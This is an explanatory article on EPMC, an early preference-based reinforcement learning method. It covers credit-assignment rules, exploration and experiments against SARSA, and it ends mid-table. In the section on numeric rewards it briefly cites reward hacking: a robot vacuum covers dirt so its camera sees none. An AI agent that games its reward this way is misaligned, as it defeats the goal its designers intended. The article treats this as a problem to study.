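# EPMC (Every-visit Preference Monte Carlo): an early method for reinforcement learning from preferences

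## Learning from comparisons before EPMC

Every-visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz of TU Darmstadt presented in the paper *EPMC* at the 2013 Asian Conference on Machine Learning. It learns from judgements that one whole run of a task went better than another, rather than from numeric rewards, and works out which action is better in the situations that came up during the runs.

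Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state and picks an action, which leads to the next state, often with some randomness. In mountain car, a standard test problem, the state is the position and speed of a car in a valley, and the actions are to accelerate forwards, accelerate backwards or coast. The engine is too weak for the car to climb straight out, so it has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. One run of the task produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

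Usually each step also yields a numeric reward. The mountain car gets −1 per step until it reaches the top, so a quick escape scores higher than a slow one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.98, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 13 percent as much as an immediate one. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Given the Q-values, an agent can improve its policy by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

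Monte Carlo methods estimate such values by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. A run can visit the same state more than once, and *Monte Carlo Methods*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes two ways of handling this. Suppose a robot crosses a slippery floor and loses 1 point per step, without discounting. In one run it passes through A, B, A and C before reaching the exit, so the return is −4 from its first visit to A and −2 from its second. In another run it goes from A to C to the exit, for a return of −2. First-visit Monte Carlo uses only the first visit to A in each run and averages −4 and −2, which gives −3. Every-visit Monte Carlo averages all three returns and gets about −2.7. Both estimates converge to the true value as the number of runs grows, and both methods work the same way for state-action pairs.

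Wirth's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), defines these terms differently, and its definitions are the relevant ones for EPMC. It calls a method "first-visit" only if each run informs just the estimate for the state and action it began with. From the robot's first run, such a method would take only −4 for A, while an every-visit method would also take −3 for B, −2 for the second visit to A and −1 for C.

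Monte Carlo estimates are noisy, so it is worth learning more from each run. The blackjack example in *Monte Carlo Methods* has only 200 states but uses 500,000 simulated games to estimate their values. A computer can easily play that many games, but it would be impractical for people to judge them all.

### The trouble with numeric rewards

One reason to use a human judge is that most real tasks do not come with rewards, so somebody has to invent them. Wirth's thesis collects examples of how this goes wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no more dirt can earn the reward by covering the dirt up. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent maximizes the reward as written without doing the job the designer intended.

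A reward can also describe the goal correctly and still make learning slow. Wirth trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright for 500 steps, using two different reward functions. One gave a point for every upright step, which directly measures the goal. The other gave a penalty for leaning, which guides the agent towards the vertical at every moment. Adding guidance of this kind is called reward shaping. The choice greatly affected how fast the agent learned, and the leaning penalty seemed to work better. However, an agent that throws the bicycle over at once gets only one penalty before the run ends, so it may score higher than one that wobbles along for hundreds of steps.

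People are also reluctant to put a number on some quantities. In 2009 Zhao and colleagues built a simulation of chemotherapy in which an agent chooses a monthly dose. A high dose shrinks the tumour but poisons the patient, and either the tumour or the toxicity can kill. To combine these effects into one reward, the researchers needed four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the patient's death. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues called the −60 a striking example of an arbitrary number. A reward of minus infinity would mean that death must be avoided above all else, but standard algorithms cannot calculate with it. Wirth points out that any finite value fixes how many cured patients make up for a dead one.

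Fürnkranz and colleagues compared courses of treatment instead. A course that the patient survives is preferred to one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, one course is preferred only if it does at least as well on peak toxicity and final tumour size, and better on at least one of them. Otherwise the two are incomparable, as are two courses that end in death. These comparisons don't require anyone to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth. In a test on 200 simulated patients, the policy learned from them had a lower death rate than random dosing or any of four constant doses.

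Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces numeric rewards with comparisons. The basic comparison is a trajectory preference, a judgement that one whole trajectory is better than another. Wirth draws on Thurstone's law of comparative judgement, a psychological theory from 1927 which holds that such choices reflect an internal scale of value that people cannot read directly. The argument for comparisons seems strongest in cases like the chemotherapy and is weaker for the vacuum cleaner, since a judge who sees only the camera's picture will also miss the hidden dirt. A comparison also provides much less information than a numeric reward for every step, so a method that relies on comparisons has to use them efficiently.

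### Searching over whole policies

Two of the approaches available by 2012 used parameterized policies. A parameterized policy is a formula with adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and learning means finding good values for them.

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) built on a method they had published the year before. Their motivating case was swarm robotics, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and nobody knows what reward a single robot should get. The robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert says whether the demonstration beats the best one so far. The program then fits a scoring function, an early relative of today's reward models, to all the expert's answers and looks for a policy that scores well. A trajectory's score is a weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spent in each of a number of typical sensor and motor conditions.

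*APRIL* improved the choice of the next demonstration. For each candidate trajectory, the program uses the weightings that fit the expert's answers so far to estimate how good the better of the candidate and the current best would be. On mountain car and the chemotherapy problem, the method needed about 15 demonstrations to match inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's own demonstration of the task.

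The search ran over neural network weights, 37 for mountain car and 397 for chemotherapy. Akrour and colleagues explain that a small change to one weight can change a robot's behaviour completely, which makes preferences hard to learn as a function of the weights. They therefore needed a separate description of what the robot does.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), asked less of the expert at a time. Their expert sees two short snippets of behaviour that begin in the same state, 10 steps long in mountain car, and picks the one closer to the behaviour he or she wants. The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind with unknown parameters θ. For any candidate θ, it estimates the distance d(ξ, θ) between a snippet ξ and what that policy would typically have done from the same start. The probability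 that the expert prefers snippet ξ₁ to snippet ξ₂ is then

Φ((d(ξ₂, θ) − d(ξ₁, θ)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how noisy the answers are. If one snippet is much closer to the target, the expert almost certainly picks it; if the two are about equally close, the answer is a coin flip. Bayes' rule turns a set of answers into a probability distribution over θ.

Choosing queries for their expected effect on that distribution helped a great deal in mountain car, where it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by the program. It helped little in acrobot, a task in which a two-link robot swings itself up into a handstand, because 25 random queries were enough. These results probably make the method look better than it is, because the expert was a program that answered using the same distance measure and the same kind of noise that the method assumes.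 Akrour and colleagues also used a simulated expert, so neither set of results shows how many queries a person would have to answer.

A well-chosen formula for the policy makes the learning problem much smaller. For mountain car, Wilson and colleagues needed only 16 parameters, applied to powers and products of the car's position and speed. But Wirth notes that such a formula can introduce errors of its own, and that designing one usually takes specific knowledge of the task. In *EPMC*, Wirth and Fürnkranz say this requirement hinders the use of preference-based methods, which they wanted non-experts to be able to use. Monte Carlo estimates avoid the requirement because averaging outcomes state by state doesn't need a formula for the policy.

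### Ranking the actions in each state

EPMC descends directly from preference-based approximate policy iteration (PBPI), the algorithm that Fürnkranz and colleagues used for the chemotherapy problem. PBPI ranks the actions available in a state rather than whole policies. It adapts an older method by Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), which tries out every action in a sample of states. If one action clearly beats all the others in a state, the older method labels it as the correct action there, and it trains a classifier on these labels to serve as the next policy. If there is no clear winner, the older method learns nothing from the state, but PBPI can still learn from it as long as one action is clearly better than another.

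PBPI starts from a random policy. One iteration, in the version that Wirth gives, goes as follows:

1. Draw k sample states.
2. In each state, take every available action n times, each time following the current policy afterwards until the run ends. A trajectory generated in this way is a rollout.
3. Compare rollouts that began in the same state with different actions. If the rollout that began with action a wins against the one that began with b, store the action preference "a is better than b in state s".
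4. Train a label ranker on the stored preferences. This is a model that takes a state as input and puts the actions in order.
5. Let the new policy pick the top-ranked action in every state. Discard the stored preferences and begin again.

In the chemotherapy experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues were more cautious at the third step. They compared ten pairs of rollouts for each pair of actions, and stored a preference only if one action had won significantly more often according to a statistical test.

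The ranker has one small model for each pair of actions, so three actions need three models. Suppose that in some state of mountain car the models give forwards 0.9 against coasting and 0.6 against backwards, and give coasting 0.3 against backwards. The two scores in each pair add up to 1. The totals are then 1.5 for forwards, 1.1 for backwards and 0.4 for coasting, so the car accelerates forwards.

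PBPI made better use of its rollouts than the classifier method did. On a task of balancing a pendulum with a choice of three forces, the classifier method got a training example from 59 percent of the sampled states and PBPI from 74 percent. With nine forces, the classifier method's share fell to 27 percent, because a single clear winner is rare when many actions are nearly alike, while PBPI's rose to 78 percent. PBPI's success rate also stayed roughly constant as the number of actions grew, while the classifier method's fell. These results are good evidence that pairwise comparisons suit this kind of learning, even where rewards exist. However, the tests used numeric returns to decide which action was better, so they don't account for the effort of asking a person.

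That price is high. If |A| is the number of actions, there are |A|(|A| − 1)/2 pairs of actions in each state, and by Wirth's count PBPI asks for

k · n · |A|(|A| − 1)/2

comparisons per iteration. With 10 states, 10 rollouts per action and three actions, this comes to 300. Five actions would make it 1,000. Fürnkranz and colleagues let PBPI run for up to ten iterations, and the largest setting in their balancing and mountain car tests, 200 states with 200 rollouts per action, would mean 120,000 comparisons per iteration even with three actions. They also tried comparing just two random actions in each state. This worked, but for a given number of preferences the success rate was about the same as before, so it offers no obvious way to ask fewer questions.

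PBPI needs many rollouts and comparisons largely because it learns little from each comparison. In Wirth's terms, it is a first-visit method. A mountain car rollout could last up to 1,000 steps, but PBPI uses a comparison of two such rollouts to learn only about the first decision. To learn about any other state, it has to start new rollouts there and ask for another comparison, so it also needs a simulator that can start from any state.

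An agent with numeric rewards can add up the rewards from any later step onwards to get a return for that step too, as with the robot's stops at B and C. A preference between whole trajectories can't be divided among their steps in this way. If two mountain car trajectories start with different actions, reach the same state at step 40 and take different actions there too, the expert may prefer the first because of its opening action, because of its action at step 40, or despite a bad action at one of those points. Working out which decisions caused the outcome is called temporal credit assignment. Learners with numeric rewards can also use the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that follow it. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted a preference-based counterpart that would carry action preferences from one state to another, and called it the key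 missing link. Without one, PBPI stores a preference for the opening action but learns nothing about the choice at step 40.

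## How EPMC learns action preferences from whole trajectories

EPMC learns from the states that two compared trajectories share. If the trajectories take different actions in a shared state, the expert's preference between the trajectories is evidence about which action is better there. This evidence is weak for any one state, but a single comparison can provide it for many states.

Wirth and Fürnkranz published two rules for turning this evidence into numbers. The probabilistic credit rule, from *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback* (2013), estimates the chance that the action taken in a shared state helped decide the preference. The numeric credit rule, from *EPMC*, uses the lengths of the trajectories to estimate how much better one action is than another. EPMC was originally the name of the version with the numeric rule, but Wirth's thesis uses it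 for the whole learning procedure, which works with either rule.

### One iteration

The procedure keeps a table with a value for every combination of a state and two actions. The value estimates how the first action compares with the second in that state. One iteration, in the version that Wirth's thesis gives, goes as follows:

1. Draw one start state.
2. Generate n rollouts from it.
3. Ask the expert to compare every pair of rollouts, which makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons.
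4. For each comparison, find the shared states where the two rollouts took different actions, and apply a credit rule to estimate which action was better.
5. Move the values in the table towards the new estimates.
6. Let the new policy pick the action with the best overall score in every state.

EPMC can use a single start state, whereas PBPI needs many, because the shared states give EPMC information about other parts of the task.

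The rollouts need to start from the same state. If one mountain car began halfway up the slope and another at the bottom, the expert might prefer the first run only because of its head start. When Wirth, Akrour and colleagues wrote *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017), they knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between trajectories with different start states.

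Comparing every pair takes one comparison for two rollouts, 15 for six and 45 for ten. An expert could settle all 45 at once by ranking the ten rollouts from best to worst, but this is demanding. Wirth and colleagues criticize methods that compare every pair, including their own, for ignoring that a comparison can take more effort to obtain than a trajectory.

The fifth step uses a learning rate α between 0 and 1:

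new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · new estimate

With α = 0.1, an old value of 0.5 and a new estimate of 0.75 give an updated value of 0.525. Unlike PBPI, EPMC keeps old evidence and gradually reduces its weight. At this α, an estimate still has about 35 percent of its original weight after ten more updates.

### Making trajectories overlap

If the agent ran its current policy n times, the rollouts would often take the same action in the states they shared, and comparing them would not help the agent learn about other actions. EPMC therefore has the first rollout of each iteration explore in every state, which means that it picks actions partly at random. Each later rollout explores only in states that an earlier rollout of the same iteration has visited, and follows the current policy in all other states.

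For example, the first rollout of the robot on the slippery floor might go through states A, B, A and C to the exit. The second rollout also starts in A, so the robot explores there and may try a different action. If this leads to a new state D, the robot follows its current policy there. If it then reaches C, it explores again. The expert's comparison of the two rollouts can inform the estimates for both A and C, since both rollouts visit them.

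Following the current policy in the other states also makes a difference in outcome more likely to come from the states the rollouts share, because the robot is then acting as well as it can everywhere else.

For exploration, Wirth and Fürnkranz adapted EXP3, a method that Auer and colleagues developed in the 1990s for bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between trying different machines and playing the best one so far. EXP3 is designed for the hardest version, in which the payouts can change in any way, so it never stops trying every machine. EPMC treats each state as a bandit problem in which the actions are the machines. One reason Wirth gives for choosing EXP3 is that the agent needs to keep exploring, so that it doesn't settle on a policy before it has learned enough about what the expert likes.

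The probability of choosing action a in state s is

π(a | s) = η/|A| + (1 − η) · exp(η G(s, a)/|A|) / Σ_b exp(η G(s, b)/|A|),

where |A| is the number of actions and the sum runs over all of them. In ordinary EXP3, G adds up an action's past payouts. EPMC has no payouts, so it adds up the scores that it computes for the action from its table, one per iteration. It divides each score by the probability of choosing the action at the time, which gives more weight to actions that it rarely chose.

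The parameter η controls how much the agent explores. With three actions and η = 0.3, every action has a probability between 0.1 and 0.8. If one action has a total G of 10 and the others have 0, the probabilities are about 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. A higher η raises the minimum probability, but it also makes the choice respond more sharply to differences in G between those limits. At η = 1, the agent chooses all actions with equal probability.

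The thesis's text and pseudocode differ slightly on how an action is chosen in a shared state. In the text, the new action must differ from the earlier one, but the pseudocode only draws an action from this distribution, which can produce the same one again. If it does, the state adds nothing to the comparison.

### The probabilistic credit rule

Suppose the expert prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. Let K be the set of states they share and |K| the number of them, counting repeated visits. Wirth and Fürnkranz call a shared state decisive if the action that τ₁ took there was better than the one that τ₂ took. They make three assumptions:

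- The reason for the preference lies in the shared states, provided that the agent acts optimally everywhere else.
- In a decisive state, the action from τ₁ is certainly the better one. The rule does not try to estimate by how much.
- If p of the shared states are decisive, the expert prefers τ₁ with probability p/|K|.

The agent doesn't know the optimal policy, so it can only satisfy the first assumption approximately, by following its current policy. The first rollout of each iteration doesn't follow even that policy, because it explores in every state, including those that no other rollout reaches. With n = 2, this rollout is part of every comparison.

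The rule then calculates how likely a given shared state is to be decisive. Before the comparison, each shared state has a probability of 1/2, as if a coin toss settled which trajectory took the better action. The probability that exactly p states are decisive is then C(|K|, p)/2^|K|, where C(|K|, p) is the number of ways to choose p states out of |K|. The two trajectories are also equally likely to win. Once the expert has preferred τ₁, Bayes' rule gives

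P(p states decisive | τ₁ preferred) = (p/|K|) · C(|K|, p) / 2^(|K|−1).

If p states are decisive, the chance that a particular shared state is one of them is p/|K|. Multiplying by this and adding up over all values of p gives a short formula:

P(s decisive | τ₁ preferred) = (|K| + 1) / (2|K|).

For example, with two shared states, the probabilities of zero, one or two decisive states before the comparison are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. After the comparison, zero is impossible, and one and two each have a probability of 1/2. A given state is decisive half the time if there is one decisive state and always if there are two, so the overall probability that it is decisive is 0.75.

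The formula is easier to understand if we take the third assumption to mean that one shared state, picked at random, determines the comparison. With probability 1/|K|, it is the state in question, and the action taken there in the preferred trajectory must be the better one. Otherwise, the comparison gives no information about this state, and the probability that this action is better stays at 1/2.

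The credit therefore falls quickly as the number of shared states grows. It is 1 for a single shared state, 0.75 for two, 0.55 for ten and 0.505 for a hundred, where 0.5 means no information. If the trajectories share only their start state, EPMC treats the winner's first action as better, just as PBPI does. If they share a hundred states, it gets a hundred estimates that are each barely better than a guess. The rule also gives every shared state the same credit, whether the action there was very harmful or made no difference. EPMC can therefore identify a good action only if that action appears in the winning trajectory more often over many comparisons.

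The coin toss is a crude starting point because it ignores the table's existing estimates of which actions are better. Wirth kept it because using those estimates took too much computing time and caused numerical instability.

To choose an action, EPMC has to combine the pairwise probabilities into one score per action. With the probabilistic rule it uses a formula that Price and colleagues proposed in 1994:

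P(a | s) = 1 / (Σ 1/P(a better than a′ | s) − (|A| − 2)),

where the sum runs over all the other actions a′. With the pairwise scores from the earlier mountain car example (0.9, 0.6 and 0.3), the formula gives forwards about 0.56, backwards 0.34 and coasting 0.08. The order is the same as when PBPI adds the values up, but coasting falls further behind because it loses so clearly to forwards. These scores also go into the totals for EXP3.

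### The numeric credit rule

*EPMC* replaces the question of whether an action was better with the question of how much better it was. The expert never reveals a return, but Wirth and Fürnkranz assume that one exists and that the expert prefers the trajectory with the higher return. They write the relation between the two returns as

R(τ₁) = x · R(τ₂).

If all rewards are positive, a preference for τ₁ means that x is greater than 1. If x were 1.2, the return of τ₁ would be 20 percent higher than that of the other trajectory. Since a return is a sample of the Q-value of the opening action, the relative Q-value of the two opening actions would be x − 1, or 0.2 in this example.

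For a later shared state, the relevant ratio is between the returns from that state onwards. Call it y. It can be quite different from x, because the two trajectories may have collected very different rewards before they got there. To estimate y, the authors assume that rewards vary little within a trajectory, which Wirth calls the low-variance assumption. The return of a trajectory with L steps and an average reward r̄ is then approximately

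R(τ) ≈ r̄ (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^L) = r̄ (1 − γ^(L+1)) / (1 − γ).

The same formula gives the return of the remainder, with the number of remaining steps m in place of L. The average reward is still unknown, but it is the same for the remainder as for the whole trajectory. If one divides the remainders' returns by each other and uses x to eliminate the averages, the result is

y ≈ x · (1 − γ^(m₁+1)) (1 − γ^(L₂+1)) / ((1 − γ^(m₂+1)) (1 − γ^(L₁+1))).

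Everything on the right except x can be found by counting steps. The expert's answer shows only that x is greater than 1, so EPMC uses a deliberate underestimate, x = 1, meaning "at least slightly better". The relative Q-value for the shared state is then y − 1.

Suppose γ is 0.98, the preferred trajectory has 100 steps, with 90 after the shared state, and the other has 60 steps, with 40 after it. By the formula, the part of the preferred trajectory after the shared state is worth about 97 percent as much as the whole trajectory. For the other trajectory, the figure is about 80 percent. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a y of about 1.22, so the estimate for the table is 0.22.

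This estimate is cautious. If the task were balancing a pole for one point per step, the true x for these two trajectories would be about 1.23 and the true y about 1.5. The rule would get the direction of the advantage right but underestimate its size by more than half.

Now suppose the expert had preferred the shorter trajectory. The formula would give a y of about 0.82, suggesting that the winner did worse from the shared state onwards. EPMC discards such estimates because they contradict the preference, and Wirth considers them probable errors. But a trajectory can win because of a good opening despite a bad action later, in which case the discarded estimate would have been correct.

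Each comparison also gives a value for the two actions in reverse order. If one action is 50 percent better than another, the other is a third worse, and in general the reverse value is −(y − 1)/y. The 0.22 in the example becomes −0.18. EPMC stores the two directions separately. Because the rule underestimates x, it understates how much better the winning action is and how much worse the losing action is. When each of two actions has won some comparisons, the estimates for either direction contain both kinds of error. EPMC averages these estimates, which cancels some of the error but not necessarily all of it.

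As printed in the thesis, the numeric rule gives a relative Q-value of zero at a common start state, because the remainder there is the whole trajectory and y therefore equals x, which the rule sets to 1. EPMC therefore learns nothing about the opening actions from this rule, whereas PBPI learns only about those actions and the probabilistic rule can give them full credit. With the numeric rule, all of the signal comes from states that the trajectories share later on. Since EPMC discards only ratios below 1, it also counts the zero as an estimate, which moves any earlier value for the start state towards zero.

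EPMC scores an action by averaging its relative Q-values against all the other actions. These values aren't probabilities, so the formula from Price and colleagues doesn't apply to them.

This also works for negative rewards, with the inequalities reversed. In mountain car, where each step gives a reward of −1, an undiscounted return of −50 is better than one of −100, so the preferred trajectory has an x of 0.5. For negative rewards, EPMC therefore discards ratios above 1. The ratios are meaningless if positive and negative rewards can cancel out, so anyone using the method has to know the sign of the rewards, even though no one has specified them.

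### What the method needs

Both credit rules need exactly the same state to appear in two trajectories, so the states have to be discrete. The table requires discrete actions as well. In mountain car, position and speed are continuous and must first be divided into cells. With 20 intervals for each and three actions, the table has 2,400 values. Large cells make trajectories overlap more often, but they also group situations that may need different actions. With very small cells, two trajectories may share no states after the start.

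A table also can't generalize from one cell to another. Fürnkranz and colleagues gave PBPI a description of each state so that its ranker could generalize to states it had not sampled. Wirth removed this ability to isolate the effect of credit assignment. Recognizing similar states would require a measure of similarity designed for each task.

In return, EPMC, unlike PBPI, doesn't need a simulator that can start from any state. It still has to return to the same start state n times per iteration, which is easy with a simulated car but would be impossible with a patient in chemotherapy.

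The expert's judgement must also depend only on information in the state description. Wirth and colleagues point out that methods that divide credit among individual steps can go wrong if the expert knows more about the situation than the agent does. For example, a doctor might prefer one course of treatment because the patient felt less sick, while the program records only tumour size and toxicity. EPMC would then attribute the preference to the doses the two courses gave in the states they shared.

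The numeric rule also depends on the assumption that rewards are nearly uniform. Wirth's thesis argues that many real tasks satisfy it, including navigation and planning, where each step has a fixed cost. In the same year, however, Wirth and colleagues wrote that many domains do not. The chemotherapy problem, with its large penalty for a patient's death, is an example. If the assumption holds perfectly, with the same reward at every step of every trajectory, there is little reason to ask an expert, because the lengths already show which trajectory is better. The expert's answers matter more when the average reward differs between trajectories but stays fairly constant within each one.

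The thesis also counts tasks with a single reward at the end, such as board games, as low-variance, which is hard to reconcile with the formula for y. If the two trajectories in the example each got one reward on their last step, both remainders would contain the full reward, discounted over 10 fewer steps in one and 20 fewer in the other. The true y would be 0.98¹⁰ · x, or about 0.82x, but the formula gives 1.22x.

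## What the experiments found, 2013 to 2017

Wirth and Fürnkranz tested EPMC on three simulated control problems that are common benchmarks for reinforcement learning methods. In cart pole, which the 2013 paper calls the inverted pendulum, the agent has to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, or not pushing at all. The other two are mountain car and acrobot. In acrobot, a two-link robot with a motor only at the joint between its links has to swing its free end above a given height. Each task has three actions, and the simulator adds random noise to every action.

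Acrobot is the hardest of the three for a method that relies on a table. Wirth's thesis divides each variable into ten intervals. Cart pole and mountain car have two variables each, so each has 100 cells and a table of 600 values. Acrobot has four variables (the angles and speeds of both joints), so it has 10,000 cells and a table of 60,000 values.

### The 2013 comparison with SARSA

In *EPMC*, Wirth and Fürnkranz compared their method with SARSA(λ), which learns from numeric rewards. SARSA stands for state–action–reward–state–action, the five pieces of information that the method uses at each step. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and then takes action a′ in the next state s′, SARSA changes its estimate of the first Q-value as follows:

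new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α (r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Suppose the mountain car's current action has a Q-value of −20. The car gets a reward of −1 and reaches a state where its next action has a Q-value of −15. With γ = 0.98, the new estimate for the first action is −1 − 0.98 · 15 = −15.7. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the action's Q-value moves a tenth of the way there, to −19.57. The λ in the name controls how much of each correction also goes to earlier steps of the run.

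EPMC converged somewhat more slowly than SARSA(λ) but produced policies that were "almost as good or better". It also had an advantage over an earlier algorithm that used the probabilistic credit rule. The result against SARSA is surprising because SARSA receives a reward after every step, while EPMC receives only a preference between two runs. Wirth's thesis reports more detailed tests of both credit rules on the same tasks, in which SARSA had a larger advantage.

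### A simulated expert

In the thesis's experiments, a program, not a person, judged the trajectories. It calculated the return of each trajectory with γ = 0.98 and marked the one with the higher return as preferred. EPMC received only the preference. The cart pole agent earned a fixed reward for every step that the pole stayed up, while the other two tasks had a fixed penalty for every step before the goal. Wirth ran each experiment 100 times and reported the median and quartiles.

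With rewards like these, the longer run always wins in cart pole and the shorter one always wins in the other two tasks, so the program could have given the same answers by counting steps. Such rewards are also ideal for the numeric credit rule, which assumes nearly uniform rewards. The thesis's appendix lists different rewards for cart pole and mountain car, with a single penalty or reward at the end of a run, but they would put the runs in the same order.

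The simulated expert is also much more reliable than a person. It never makes a mistake, and it can tell a run of 200 steps from one of 201. The experiments therefore show how much EPMC can learn from perfect answers, but not how many real answers it would need or whether it would still converge if some were wrong. They also don't test EPMC on tasks where nobody can write down a good reward, which is where preferences seem most useful, because all three tasks have an obvious one.

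People may judge behaviour by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available, rather than by return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider this alternative and discuss evidence against the common assumption that people compare short segments of behaviour by adding up the rewards in them. Regret and return give the same order for two complete runs from the same start unless luck plays a part, as it does in all three of these tasks. A person might therefore prefer a well-driven car slowed by bad luck to a badly driven one that got out sooner.

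To tune EPMC, Wirth tried 1,000 combinations of its three adjustable parameters, which include the learning rate α and the exploration parameter η. This was possible because the expert was simulated. Even with only one run of 300 comparisons per combination, a person would have had to make 300,000 judgements before the reported experiments began.

Other researchers tested their methods in much the same way. In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues found that nearly all methods outside robotics and chess had been tested on standard toy problems with preferences calculated from returns. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) still used preferences from a script with access to the true reward for their main simulated tests, and described this as common practice.

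### How many comparisons EPMC needed

Wirth varied the number of rollouts per iteration from two to ten while keeping the total number of comparisons the same. With fewer rollouts per iteration, the policy is updated more often, but each update is based on fewer comparisons. For a total of 900 comparisons, two rollouts per iteration would mean 900 updates and 1,800 rollouts, while ten would mean 20 updates and 200 rollouts.

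With the numeric rule, EPMC converged in all three tasks using a single comparison per iteration, and collecting more before each update didn't help. With the probabilistic rule, one comparison was also enough in mountain car, but EPMC needed 15 in cart pole and 45 in acrobot, the largest number Wirth tried.

Wirth concluded that it is better to update the policy and ask about the new one than to keep asking about the old one. This is probably partly because many answers in a large batch are redundant. If an expert is consistent, 22 well-chosen comparisons are always enough to rank ten rollouts, so at least 23 of the 45 pairwise answers could have been worked out from the others.

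The numeric rule did much better than the probabilistic rule in cart pole and acrobot. In mountain car, the probabilistic rule converged slightly faster, but the numeric rule ended with a slightly better policy. Wirth took the results as evidence that prior knowledge about the rewards is worth using. They support this only for correct prior knowledge, since the assumption of uniform rewards was exactly true in these experiments.

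EPMC also needed far fewer comparisons than its predecessor, PBPI. In cart pole and mountain car, Wirth found that the comparisons EPMC needed to converge would be enough for only one iteration of PBPI, even at the smallest settings Fürnkranz and colleagues used. Those settings required 300 comparisons per iteration, so EPMC needed between 300 and 600.

The gap is large, but it comes from a calculation. The thesis has no graph comparing the two algorithms, and it doesn't show how good PBPI's policy would be after that one iteration or whether PBPI could work with smaller settings. Wirth didn't claim a similar gap for acrobot, where the graphs run to 2,000 comparisons.

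Even 300 comparisons would take a person five hours at one a minute. By 2017, according to Wirth and colleagues, typical state-of-the-art methods needed between 5 and 40 preferences to find an optimal policy in toy tasks of this kind. They also warn that results from different papers are usually not directly comparable, because researchers changed details such as the noise and the description of the state.

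### How much exploration helped

Wirth also tested how the exploration parameter η affected learning with one comparison per iteration. With the numeric rule, the best value was about 0.35 in cart pole and mountain car and about 0.6 in acrobot. At 0.6, every action has a 20 to 60 percent probability in the states where the agent explores, so the agent often tries actions that look worse.

The effect of a poorly chosen η depended on the task and the rule. In cart pole, the numeric rule converged with almost any η, but extreme values made the worst quarter of the runs much worse. In mountain car, the numeric rule was very sensitive to η, whereas the probabilistic rule was hardly affected by it. In cart pole, however, the probabilistic rule's median run did not converge within 600 comparisons at any η, and in acrobot the rule hardly converged at all. Wirth concluded that good exploration matters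 once credit assignment works well, but that this version of EXP3 probably doesn't suit every task.

### What EPMC loses without rewards

To compare EPMC with SARSA, Wirth counted trajectories instead of preferences and used ten rollouts per iteration, which gives EPMC the most comparisons per trajectory. SARSA was clearly better in cart pole, better by a smaller margin in acrobot and slightly better in mountain car.

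EPMC may have done worse than SARSA because the expert says which trajectory is better but not by how much, or because EPMC can learn only about states that the trajectories share. To separate these explanations, Wirth tested a version of the numeric rule with graded preferences, which was given the exact ratio x between the two returns. Ordinary EPMC assumes that x is 1. The graded version did only slightly better in all three tasks, so Wirth thought that SARSA's advantage probably came from getting feedback on every step, including those in states that only one trajectory visits.

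The test is good evidence that knowing x would not have closed the gap in these tasks, but in some of them x contained little information. With γ = 0.98, rewards more than 200 steps away hardly affect the return. If one acrobot run takes 200 steps and another reaches the limit of 500, their discounted returns differ by less than 2 percent, so the assumption that x is 1 is almost right. x matters more for short cart pole runs, because a run of 40 steps has a return about 67 percent higher than one of 20.

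The test also doesn't isolate unshared states as the cause of SARSA's advantage. SARSA can update its estimates after every step, while EPMC in this setting had to wait for ten complete trajectories, so it updated its policy only 50 times in 500 trajectories. Wirth's results suggest that frequent updates are valuable. SARSA also explores differently, and it can use the estimated value of the next state, which EPMC can't. A more direct test would have given SARSA rewards only in shared states and measured how much of its advantage disappeared.

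The thesis's results look less favourable to EPMC than the 2013 claim partly because they measure something different. In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz separated speed from policy quality and conceded that EPMC was slower. The thesis compares methods by number of trajectories, up to 500 in mountain car and acrobot, so a method that learns slowly looks worse even if it would eventually catch up.

The results also depended on tuning. Wirth first tried 625 parameter settings for SARSA, and in mountain car none beat the preference learner. SARSA won only after Wirth tried another 625. If Wirth had stopped at the first 625, the mountain car result would have agreed with the 2013 claim. Wirth concluded that SARSA can be harder to tune than EPMC. That may be true, but the first SARSA search was also coarser, with five values for each of four parameters, compared with ten for each of EPMC's three.

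### When rewards are not uniform

The three main tasks satisfy the numeric rule's assumption so well that Wirth used a separate task to see what happens when the assumption fails. The agent had to cross a five-by-five grid from the upper left corner to the lower right. Each step had a penalty drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation Wirth varied. The table shows how much worse EPMC's policy was than the best SARSA policy.

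| Mean penalty | Standard deviation | Deviation relative to mean | Loss with ordinary preferences | Loss with graded preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| −50 | 2 | 4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| −50 | 5 | 10% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| −10 | 1 | 10% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
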